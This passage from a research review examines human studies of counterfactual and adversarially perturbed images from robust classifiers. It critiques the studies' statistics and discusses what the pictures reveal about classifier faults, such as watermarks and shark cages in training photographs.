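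Volunteers rated even the l1.5 pictures as realistic in fewer than four votes out of ten. That figure is hard to judge because they did not rate any unaltered photographs for comparison. For some target classes, no norm produced meaningful features within its budget. This happened in the worst-rated set, where the goal was to turn a paddle into a bearskin (a tall fur hat). Sets like this lower the percentages for every norm and provide little evidence about which norm is best.

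### How firm are the differences?

Boreiko and colleagues compared l1.5 with l2 and report p-values of 0.02 for realism, 0.00005 for subtlety and 0.6 for meaningfulness. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two norms were equally good. Their test treats every vote as independent, and the p-values are about what 1,400 independent votes per norm would give. But the votes came from 18 people. Someone who dislikes background changes will mark down many l2 pictures, so 94 votes from that person carry less information than one vote each from 94 people.

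Some of this dependence is harmless because each volunteer judged all three norms. A person who calls nearly everything realistic raises all three percentages and hardly affects the gaps between them. The dependence that matters comes from differences in how much volunteers preferred l1.5 to l2. A better test would subtract each person's l2 percentage from their l1.5 percentage and analyse the 18 differences.

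For realism, the average difference is 4.4 percentage points. With 18 people, this would be significant at the 5% level only if the individual differences had a standard deviation below about 9 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points if everyone rated all 94 sets and judged the two versions independently, so even modest differences in taste could make the result insignificant. For subtlety, the average difference is 7.6 points and the limit is about 15, so that result is much more likely to be significant. A full analysis would also have to account for the clustering of votes by photograph.

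### The same method in different company

Augustin and colleagues asked the same three questions when they later compared l1.5 pictures with pictures from two diffusion methods on 44 cases. The l1.5 pictures explained the same network as before but received quite different ratings.

| l1.5 pictures | Beside l1 and l2 pictures | Beside diffusion pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 50 | 150 |
| Realistic | 38.2% | 24.6% |
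| Meaningful | 63.1% | 48.4% |
| Subtle | 49.1% | 50.6% |

A budget three times as large should have made the features of the target class stronger, but participants voted them meaningful less often. One likely reason is that participants in the later study saw the l1.5 pictures alongside pictures from image generators, which makes the artefacts in the l1.5 pictures more noticeable. The photographs, target classes and participants also differed, so the two studies do not establish the cause. Percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

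The follow-up also shows that people can find an image realistic but not meaningful. When Blended Diffusion, the image-editing method in the comparison, tried to turn a siamang (a black gibbon) into a gorilla, 80% of participants found the result realistic and 20% found it meaningful. The method had left the photograph essentially unchanged, and people will rate an unchanged photograph as realistic.

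Researchers can also test realism without asking for opinions. In the retinal study by Ilanchezian and colleagues, experts had to spot the generated image among three. Guessing would be right a third of the time, which gives the result a fixed reference point that a share of votes lacks. The statistical model again treats all 800 answers from ten people as independent, but the gap between diffusion and pixel-based images is so large that this hardly matters.

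Generated images of healthy eyes were easier to recognize as fake than those of diseased eyes, possibly because the diffusion model smooths the image when it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them.

### Ratings of gradient maps

Bhusal and colleagues ran a larger study, but with saliency maps instead of altered pictures. They showed 65 graduate students, all with at least a year of experience in computer vision, plain gradient maps for 20 small pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each picture had maps from three networks: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with the smoothing block. The order was random, and the students did not know which network a map came from.

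Participants rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and the other was that, based on the explanation, they trusted the model's classification. At the end, they compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
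|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (mean) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training raised the sufficiency and trust ratings by about one point each. Smoothing added another third of a point to sufficiency but only 0.06 to trust. The smoothed maps clearly won the side-by-side comparison, with 58%, but their ratings were only slightly above the middle of the scale. A forced choice can turn a small but consistent difference into a large majority, so this result is not evidence of strong approval.

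The students' comments help explain the ratings. They often called the standard network's maps "too noisy" and the adversarially trained network's maps "sharper but incomplete", and some complained that the latter missed structure around the object. They praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better. Sparsity cannot explain this preference, because smoothing left the Gini index almost unchanged on both sets of pictures. The students seem to have wanted connected shapes, which fits the poor ratings of the scattered l1 dots.

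The study's statistics should be read with some caution. Bhusal and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-69}$ for the comparison of all three networks. Together with the reported test statistics, these values imply 280 ratings per network, but 65 students rating 20 pictures should have produced 1,300. The analysis may have used a subset of the ratings or averages of them.

The two adversarially trained networks differ in trust by only 0.06, so the p-value of about $3\times10^{-11}$ is also surprisingly small. Even with all 1,300 ratings, a p-value that low would require the students to have given both maps the same trust rating roughly nine times out of ten. Whatever its p-value, the difference is too small to matter in practice. The one-point gap between standard and adversarial training is large enough to be believable despite the surprising p-values.

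### Clutter

The number of marks in a picture is a poor guide to how clear people find it, even though complaints about noise suggest that fewer are better. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to think aloud while they read facial expressions from photographs, saliency maps, outlines and two kinds of computer-drawn sketch. Both kinds of sketch had 24 strokes, but one only imitated the photograph, while the other concentrated its strokes on parts of the face, such as the eyebrows and mouth, that a classifier used to recognise the expression.

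One participant said of the first kind that "too many lines make it hard to tell the surprised expression". Others found the second kind intuitive because the lines emphasised what they would have looked at themselves. Both kinds had the same number of strokes, so the difference must lie in where the lines went and how well they fitted together. The saliency maps were sparse in a sense, but one participant found them meaningless without the photograph.

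The second kind of sketch used lighter strokes for less important lines, and these distracted some participants. The faint background changes in an l2 difference map might also distract people, especially after magnification. In a second study, ten people looked at photographs of skin lesions with the drawings laid over them, and one found the richer sketches slower to understand than a plain outline. These are a few people's remarks about sketches, so they only suggest what to test with perturbations.

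### Do automatic scores predict what people say?

Researchers often use a formula instead of human ratings. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) scores the "understandability" of a visual counterfactual by the Hoyer sparsity of the change, measured in the features of a separate network rather than in pixels. In pixels, the sparsest change can be the least understandable, as the votes on l1 pictures show. Sparsity may be a better measure for features that correspond to whole concepts, but only ratings by people could confirm that.

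FID has a mixed record as a substitute for votes on realism. For the network in the first rating study, it ranked the three norms in the same order as the volunteers did. In the follow-up it disagreed with them:

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Votes for realism |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 17.6 | 34.7% |
| l1.5 counterfactuals | 25.6 | 24.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 52.2% |

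Augustin and colleagues had changed how they computed the score. They divided the ImageNet classes into two groups, turned pictures from each group into classes from the other, and compared the results with real photographs of the new classes. Unaltered photographs score a poor 41.5, so a method scores worse if its pictures don't show the target class. Participants, however, could call an unchanged picture of a siamang perfectly realistic, which partly explains why the score and the votes disagree.

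Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, made a broader comparison, but with counterfactuals that change entries in a table, such as the odour of a mushroom, rather than images. They had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on five qualities, including understandability, plausibility and satisfaction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The researchers then compared these ratings with seven common automatic metrics, such as the number of changed features and the distance from the original.

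Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating. It measures how much closer the counterfactual lies to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The correlation was 0.31, so the metric accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

Some correlations were stronger within a single dataset but did not hold in the others. For example, a metric that measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other correlated negatively with several ratings in the mushroom dataset and positively in the obesity dataset. Combining metrics helped little. The best of 127 combinations explained a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals.

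Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity. However, the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a negative correlation with the number of changes indicates a preference for fewer changes only if the researchers reversed the ratings before the analysis. Either way, the overall correlations are weak and the datasets disagree.

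With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It is good evidence against substituting these metrics for people's ratings, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. The result may not transfer to images, where a person may see a change to 100,000 pixel values as one new ear.

### What ratings leave out

The trust ratings of Bhusal and colleagues look less reassuring beside the accuracy of the three networks.

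| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students had the least trust in the classifications of the most accurate network. Someone who expects attacks has good reason to prefer a robust network, but the statement was about trusting a classification, and the robust networks were wrong about twice as often on ordinary pictures. A clearer picture can therefore raise trust without improving anyone's judgement of the classifier. Earlier experiments with counterfactual explanations, reviewed by Liedeker and colleagues, also found that comprehension can improve without a gain in trust or satisfaction, and that trust or satisfaction can improve without a gain in comprehension. A rating study could include misclassified pictures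 and test whether people trust those classifications less.

In the tabular study, answers to the five questions were so strongly correlated that a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation. People asked separately about understanding, plausibility and satisfaction may largely be reporting one general impression, so asking more questions does not necessarily provide more information.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected about 633,000 ratings of image explanations from 24 people, mostly for saliency maps and explanations that list concepts, and trained a network to predict the ratings. For each picture, they then chose the explanation with the highest predicted rating from several options. The chosen explanations were hardly more faithful than the average one. They scored 0.063 on a correlation that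 measures whether the features marked as important affect the classifier's output, compared with 0.058 for all explanations.

The researchers also optimised saliency maps for the predicted rating alone. The maps began to "hallucinate zones of interest" and left out other areas. The optimisation took no account of the classifier, and the predicted rating did not penalise maps for ignoring it. Some of the invented zones may be due to errors in the prediction, which only roughly imitates human judgement. Its rank correlation with the most common human rating was about 0.5, compared with 0.84 for an individual participant. But the participants also could not independently check what the classifier used.

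Votes on whether a counterfactual is "meaningful" have the same gap, and they can count against a useful explanation. When Boreiko and colleagues changed pictures towards the class "granny smith", a kind of apple, the l1.5 changes often looked like text, which the classifier had apparently learned from watermarks on its training photographs. A participant who knows what an apple looks like should vote that the text is not meaningful, even though it reveals a fault in the classifier.

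## Can people recognise what a dense perturbation shows?

People rated pictures with dense changes as less realistic, but such pictures can still be readable. In the most direct experiment, people who did not know the target category chose it about 60% of the time, even though the l2 budget let the changes spread over the whole photograph. That result required a robust classifier and a larger budget than most explanations use, and the participants saw the whole altered photograph. There is much less evidence that people can read a difference map alone.

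### Altered digits

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) report an early pilot study with 11 people. They compared small networks trained in three ways: ordinary training, *defensive distillation* (learning from the output probabilities of an earlier network), and *gradient regularisation*, which adds the squared l2 norm of the input gradient to the training loss and so works much like adversarial training with an l2 budget.

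The researchers altered images of digits until each network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they used a sparse attack that changes one or two pixels at a time. On SVHN's photographed house numbers, they used a dense attack that repeatedly adjusts every pixel value according to the sign of its gradient. Each participant looked at 30 pictures without being told the original digit and typed the two answers that a reasonable classifier would most plausibly give.

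| Network | Read as target: MNIST, sparse | Read as target: SVHN, dense | Mistake reasonable: MNIST | Mistake reasonable: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-regularised | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

People often read the densely altered digits as the target digit, so density alone did not prevent recognition. But this study doesn't establish whether dense changes are easier to read than sparse ones, because the two attacks used different sets of digits.

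The advantage of gradient regularisation is also uncertain. Eleven people judged 30 pictures each, so every percentage is based on only about 50 to 60 answers. The gap between 46.3% and 40.0% is consistent with 25 of 54 answers against 24 of 60, which is no real difference. The "reasonable" columns show larger gaps, but they also count pictures that participants marked as unrecognisable, so a network could score well by producing illegible digits. Ross and Doshi-Velez report p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 for these columns when comparing against the ordinary network. They did not test adversarially trained networks on people.

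Participants' comments on the sparse MNIST examples were clearer. They described many of the regularised network's digits as "actually fairly convincing", and several could see no difference between the examples from the other two networks.

### Altered animals

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a much larger experiment with photographs. They showed 119 people recruited online each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

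The perturbations came from four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In one version of the experiment, the search only had to move the picture away from its original category, and in the other it had to move it towards a chosen category, such as from dog to crab. The researchers also used pictures of circles and triangles to estimate how often each participant answered carelessly, and made a small correction for this.

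At a perturbation budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. In the targeted version, perturbations from the networks trained with budgets of 3 and 10 each led people to choose the target about 60% of the time. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect.

Two comparisons help separate the effect of a perturbation's structure from that of its size. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports in its supplement that random noise within the same l2 budget of 30 raised the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, which is within the margin of error. Gaziv and colleagues also blended in a real photograph of the target category, scaled to fit the budget, but this did not make people choose the target more often. The budget allows an average change of at most 0.08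 per value, or about 20 of the 256 brightness levels, and a real photograph at that strength is apparently too faint to compete with the original. Perturbations generated with the robust network were much more effective within the same budget.

People often chose the target category across different sets of starting pictures. With a budget of 30, they chose it 51% of the time for pictures from another source showing the same nine categories, and 55% of the time for miscellaneous photographs, some taken with a smartphone. In a separate test with a budget of 20, people chose a category other than the original about equally often at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

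The experiment did not measure how the changes were distributed over the pictures. Perturbations with an l2 budget are usually dense, but much of the visible change may still lie in a few places, such as a new pair of claws. So the results show that people can recognise an l2 perturbation without an extra sparsity constraint, but not that the faint changes in the background help them do so.

### l2 against l-infinity

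Gaziv and colleagues compared the norms much less formally, by eye. They made some pictures with an l-infinity budget and judged that the target categories appeared about as strongly as with l2. They thought the l2 pictures looked slightly cleaner, which fits the smoother texture of l2 perturbations. The supplement shows example pictures but no answers from participants.

The norm used to train the classifier seemed to matter more than the norm used in the search. The researchers report that networks trained with l-infinity budgets were significantly less effective than l2-trained networks at moving pictures towards a target, but they give no percentages. This agrees with the FID scores of Boreiko and colleagues, so an l2-trained network is the better choice for readable pictures, whichever norm limits the search.

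Of the three networks, the one with intermediate robustness did best. Trained with a budget of 3, it needed smaller perturbations to disrupt people's answers than the network trained with a budget of 10. The network trained with a budget of 1 also did worse. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak with an automatic measure of how natural a network's gradients look.

### What a multiple-choice answer can show

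Choosing the target from a list is easier than naming it unprompted. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people can work out which label a machine gave to an adversarial image, including handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed. In reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argued that people's agreement with the machine was weak and varied widely between people and pictures. It attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When the experiments controlled for such details, agreement fell to near chance.

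This criticism partly applies to the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which people chose among nine buttons. A green smear may be enough for people to choose "frog" if no other option is green. People chose the target 70% of the time when the search started from random noise, more often than when it started from a photograph, even though the researchers say the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. The noise contained no other animal that people could choose instead, so a few features suggestive of the target could be enough.

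However, guessing cannot explain the whole result. Participants had the same buttons for the standard network's pictures, but those perturbations did not make them choose the target. The robust network's perturbations must have contained something that people could see and associate with the right category.

A multiple-choice test can also detect influences too weak to count as recognition. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used groups of standard networks to make l-infinity perturbations. In one experiment, 396 people saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and had unlimited time to choose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Neither version showed a cat, but one had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.

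People chose the version with the unflipped perturbation 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance (95% confidence interval). The budgets ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and the bias grew with the budget. Perturbations from standard networks can therefore carry a trace of the target class that people respond to. But a bias of six points means that people choose correctly 56 times out of 100 instead of 50, which is too small a difference for the picture to work as an explanation.

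### Explanations use smaller budgets

Boreiko and colleagues used an l2 budget of 12, as did Roberts and Tsiligkaridis in their pictures of misclassified photographs. For the most effective network in the animal experiment, Gaziv and colleagues estimate that the probability of people choosing the target rose above 10% at a budget of about 9. At a budget of 12, people would probably choose the target much less often than the 60% measured at 30. Gaziv and colleagues also list thresholds of 47 and 196 for less effective methods, but these are hard to interpret because they lie outside the range of 0 to 30 that the team describes searching.

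A low rate of target choices is compatible with visible changes, so this result need not conflict with the votes that Boreiko and colleagues collected, in which 64% found the l2 changes meaningful at a budget of 12. Those volunteers knew the target class and judged whether its features had appeared. The participants of Gaziv and colleagues did not know the target and could give only one answer, so someone who noticed crab-like claws on an obvious dog would still press "dog".

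How similar the classes are also matters. Turning a dog into a crab requires changing most of the animal, while turning a cougar into a cheetah may only require adding spots. Explanations often compare similar classes, where a small perturbation budget covers more of the difference, but viewers need to know the classes well enough to tell them apart. Gaziv and colleagues chose nine broad categories because most people do not know ImageNet's finer ones.

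### Perturbations towards the correct class

A perturbation can also strengthen what is already in the picture. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to raise the score of the correct class and tested whether this made animals easier to recognise. They showed pictures from 16 categories to 62 people, with each picture visible for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% on pictures perturbed with an l2 budget of 20. Three conventional ways of improving contrast and lighting did not help, even though they changed the pictures by a larger l2 distance.

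The changes probably removed features as well as adding them. In one photograph labelled "antelope", the search blurred or nearly erased some buffalo in the background. Some of the dense change outside an object may therefore help viewers by removing distractions, and a sparser method might leave it out.

Talbot and colleagues then tested whether altered pictures help people learn unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four types of skin lesion or two types of colon tissue. They practised on 128 pictures, with feedback after each answer, and then took a test of 40 unaltered pictures without feedback. The full method, L-WISE, starts with pictures that are easy for the network to classify and strengthens their class features, then gradually moves to harder pictures and weaker perturbations.

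People who practised with the method beat chance on the test by a wider margin than people who practised on ordinary pictures. The margin was 58% larger for moths, 72% larger for skin lesions and 33% larger for colon tissue. For skin lesions, accuracy was 47% with the method and 38% without it, where guessing gives 25%. Practice with the method also took 20% to 23% less time.

For moths and skin lesions, the researchers also tested each part of the method separately, with about 30 people in most groups:

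| Practice pictures | Moths: test accuracy | Skin lesions: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with fading perturbations | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy pictures first, no enhancement | 49% | 44% |
| Easier pictures in shuffled order, no enhancement | 58% | 45% |
| Both enhancement and selection | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone raised accuracy above chance by 47% for moths and 57% for skin lesions, so the benefit did not come only from choosing easier pictures. The perturbations were small. Their l2 budget was 8 in the first practice block, halved after each block, and was zero after the sixth. Learners can evidently benefit from perturbations smaller than those in most explanations.

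It is less clear that participants learned by reading the perturbations. Showing easier, unaltered pictures in shuffled order worked as well as enhancement, and combining the two methods was not significantly better than using either alone. Perhaps enhancement only makes pictures easier, and people learn more from easy pictures. Talbot and colleagues suggest that enhancement draws attention to useful features, such as a dot on each wing of one moth species, but they did not ask participants what they had noticed.

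Strong enhancement can also mislead people about what a class looks like. At high budgets, benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out a real difference from melanoma, which often has an irregular border, but it hides how varied benign moles are.

### Teaching with a visible comparison

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used a more localised method to teach bird species. It takes two photographs that a classifier assigns to different species and divides the network's internal representation of each into a 7 by 7 grid. It then looks for the cell from one photograph that, when it replaces a cell in the other, most increases the score for the species in the photograph it came from. The learner sees the two regions highlighted, such as the birds' beaks.

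In their experiment, 26 graduate students practised on nine pictures of two species at a time and then classified five new pictures from memory. When students made a mistake during practice, one group saw the paired regions, another saw a Grad-CAM saliency map, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong.

| Feedback after a mistake | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 71.1% |
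| Grad-CAM map | 74.3% |
| Paired regions | 78.8% |

The paired regions did best, but the evidence is weak. Goyal and colleagues report 87% confidence that the paired regions beat feedback without an explanation, short of the usual 95%, and only 51% confidence that they beat Grad-CAM. In a smaller study of nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the paired regions and 61.7% without an explanation.

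Guessing gives 50% in this test, so the main study's relative gain above chance was 36%, compared with 47% and 57% for enhancement alone in L-WISE. These results show that a dense change can help learners even when nothing marks where to look. They don't establish that dense perturbations teach better than highlighted regions, because the tasks, the amount of practice and the participants all differed.

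Animation can also make a change visible. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) showed some participants videos in which a diffusion model gradually turned one kind of picture into another. After three minutes of study, participants labelled 50 pictures of simulated black holes. Those who studied the videos averaged 90% correct, compared with 78% for those who studied only separate examples of the two types.

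Each group had only ten people. The method also produces the change without a classifier, using the direction between the two classes' averages in the internal representation of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. The videos therefore show how CLIP and the diffusion model represent the difference between the classes, not what a given classifier relies on. Still, a video lets viewers watch the change without interpreting a separate map of it, and it would work equally well for perturbations of a robust classifier.

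### Reading the difference map alone

Participants in the studies by Gaziv and colleagues and by Talbot and colleagues saw the altered photographs. The L-WISE paper prints difference maps, magnified five times, for its readers, but the learners did not see them. Success with the altered photographs does not imply success with the maps, because a perturbation often makes sense only when seen with the picture underneath.

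The colours in a difference map can mislead people. Suppose an orange patch has red, green and blue values of (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), and the search turns it grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The perturbation is (−0.4, 0, 0.4), which appears as a strong blue, (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), on a difference map that uses mid-grey for no change. Someone who reads the map as a picture would conclude that the classifier responds to blue, although the altered photograph contains no blue there.

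Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether people can recognise anything in a perturbation shown alone. They used standard ImageNet networks and an attack that only pushes the picture away from its correct class. For each of 200 photographs, they made ten noisy copies, computed a perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 results. Participants chose from 20 classes and identified the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

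So a perturbation can be highly recognisable without the photograph, even when the networks were not robustly trained. But averaging was essential, because perturbations from a single network looked like noise. When Menn and colleagues tested these on another network instead of people, it identified the class about 5% of the time, compared with 56% for the averaged perturbations from the same attack.

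People also recognised the original object rather than a new class. To make a shark harder to classify, the perturbation lowers the contrast of the shark's features, so the averaged map looks like a shark with light and dark reversed. A person can name the shark without learning which class the classifier would predict instead. An explanation that pushes a picture towards another class may also weaken features of the original object, so its difference map could mix an outline of that object with features of the target class.

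Menn and colleagues also tried attacks with a target class. When they pushed an image of a hen towards the class "cock", the averaged perturbation made the comb larger and redder. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the networks' changes tended to cancel out when averaged because there are many ways to turn one into the other. The researchers judged these pictures themselves and did not test them on participants.

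A robust network's perturbation needs less averaging to look clean, so people might recognise its difference maps too. We can't tell from these experiments, because Menn and colleagues used only standard networks, and the experiments with robust networks showed whole pictures rather than difference maps. Lyu and colleagues observed that digit perturbations made little sense until they were added to the digits, which is a reason for doubt. For now, it is safer to show the altered picture beside the original and use the difference map only to locate the changes.

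### When people and robust classifiers disagree

A robust classifier can be confident that a picture shows the target class when people see something else. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested this with 1,008 pictures from an image generator. Each was designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently choose different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

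The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average over all four had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers and each human answer therefore matched exactly one of them. A classifier that classified the pictures as people do could still have scored far above the others, but none did.

The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative, because the researchers did not use them to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All the classifiers came from the l-infinity category of a robustness leaderboard or had similar training, so l2-trained networks might agree with participants more often. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population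 activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), a follow-up to the animal experiment, measured neural activity in monkeys, so it does not test whether people can recognise the perturbations.

People and networks can disagree sharply about a picture when nothing keeps it close to a real photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and searched for pictures that produced nearly the same activity inside a network as a given photograph. When the activity was matched in the late layers of standard networks, people recognised the pictures at close to chance level, although the networks still classified them correctly. Changes to training and design made such pictures more recognisable, but in every network tested they remained much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

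Explanations start from a real photograph and can change it only by a limited amount, which rules out many of these strange pictures. But people may not recognise the target class even when the confidence score is high, so recognition must be tested separately.

Recognising the class also does not show why the classifier chose it. A participant may press "crab" because of the claws when the classifier responded mainly to the colour, and a recognition test cannot detect the difference.

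## Do these pictures help people find out what a classifier has learned?

Counterfactuals of robust classifiers have helped researchers find real faults, including one that standard classifiers also have. There is much less evidence that the pictures help engineers or clinicians find faults, or help anyone predict a classifier's answers.

### Watermarks on apples

Boreiko and colleagues suspected that the text-like marks in "granny smith" counterfactuals came from watermarks, because almost none of the training photographs of these apples contained ordinary text. They looked through the 1,300 photographs and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes contain watermarked photographs too, but apparently none has so many copies of the same mark.

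They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs. The robust classifier had correctly labelled one photograph of a bell pepper with a confidence of 0.95, but with the watermark added it labelled the photograph "granny smith" with a confidence of 0.65. The table shows the effect on three classifiers. Precision is the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" that show one, and recall is the share of granny smith pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

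| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, "granny smith" | Recall, "granny smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| NS-EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The large falls in precision come from few pictures. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 30,000 photographs, with 30 in each class. If that is right, the watermark raised the number of photographs of other objects labelled "granny smith" from 14 to 27 for the robust classifier, from 3 to 22 for the standard ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for the third network, out of nearly 30,000.

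Even so, "granny smith" accounted for far more than its share of the new mistakes. The overall losses in accuracy amount to about two extra mistakes per class for the robust network, four for the standard ResNet-50 and one for the third network, while mistakes for "granny smith" rose by 13, 19 and 10. Boreiko and colleagues note that the watermark contains lines typical of bows, safety pins and reels, so those classes may have gained mistakes as well. But it contains nothing typical of an apple, so the watermarked training photographs are the best explanation. Repeating the test with a different watermark would show how specific the effect is.

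NS-EfficientNet-B7 was trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and on JFT-300M, a much larger private collection. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that JFT-300M contains the same watermarks, but this inference is weaker because the network could have learned them from ImageNet alone.

In this case, the counterfactuals only raised a suspicion. Confirming it took a search of the training set and an experiment on new pictures. The class "tench", a fish, provided a useful check on the method because researchers already knew that many training photographs of tench show anglers holding up their catch. Some pictures altered to look more like a tench to the classifier acquired human fingers or faces.

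### The fin and the cage

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis started from random noise and searched for a "white shark" in two ways. The l2 search produced what looked like a diving cage. Their sparser l1-q search produced a fin and the black-and-white pattern of a shark's body. A developer who saw only the sparse picture would probably have concluded that the classifier had learned what white sharks look like, and would have had no reason to check the training photographs for cages.

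However, Boreiko and colleagues found the cage with the l1.5 norm, which also makes changes sparser. When they changed a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared coming in from the left, but when they changed it towards "white shark", only a grid appeared. Such grids appeared very often for white sharks but not for tiger sharks or hammerheads. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the cage that protects the photographer.

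The difference may come from how each method distributes the change across the image. Suppose that a fin would cover 1% of the pixel values and a cage 10%, and that the gradient is 3 on the fin, 2 on the cage and zero elsewhere. An l1-q step that keeps the top 1% of values puts all its change on the fin, while the best l1.5 step puts 82% on the cage and the best l2 step puts 87% there. Changing only the values with the largest gradients can therefore hide a feature that has smaller gradients but covers a larger area, even when a method that favors those values less strongly would show it.

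This is only one possible explanation. A search with many steps may add the cage after it has finished the fin. The two teams also started from different pictures and used different versions of a robust network. But artefacts in plain l1 counterfactuals also hid the cages and watermarks, so anyone looking for faults should view an l1.5 or l2 picture alongside any sparser one.

If a classifier has learned both fins and cages, the sparse l1-q picture correctly shows one of them, and more clearly than a picture that mixes the two. But a reader who treats it as a complete account may wrongly conclude that the classifier hasn't learned the other.

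The evidence for the cage is weaker than for the watermark, because neither team pasted bars into other underwater photographs to see whether the classifier's answer changed to "white shark". People also need to know what the training photographs contain to recognise the grid as a cage, and most users of a classifier have never seen those photographs.

### Showing people what a neuron responds to

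Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, tested pictures from a robust network on people who had not made them. Their debugging tool, Barlow, looks for kinds of photograph that a classifier often gets wrong:

1. It runs each photograph through a robust ResNet-50 and records how strongly each neuron in the second-to-last layer responds.
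2. For one class at a time, it selects the 20 neurons whose responses reveal most about whether the classifier under study made a mistake.
3. It fits a small decision tree that splits the photographs by these responses, in search of groups with unusually many mistakes.
4. It shows the user what the neuron behind each split responds to.

The last step uses three rows of pictures. The first shows the photographs that activate a neuron most, the second adds heatmaps to them, and the third shows them perturbed to activate the neuron even more. For one neuron, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The perturbations strengthened the limbs and tail, which suggested that the neuron responded to limbs and tails.

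The perturbations had a budget of 500. If Singla and colleagues measured it in l2, it imposed no limit, since even turning a whole picture of this size from black to white gives an l2 size of only 388. The perturbations also had no sparsity constraint, so these pictures resemble dense counterfactuals, but the perturbations are much stronger than most and target one neuron instead of a class.

In a crowd study, 312 people gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 of these visualisations. Asked which part was most useful, they chose as follows:

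| Most useful part | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 43.18% |
| Perturbed pictures | 17.67% |
| Both | 32.14% |
| Neither | 7% |

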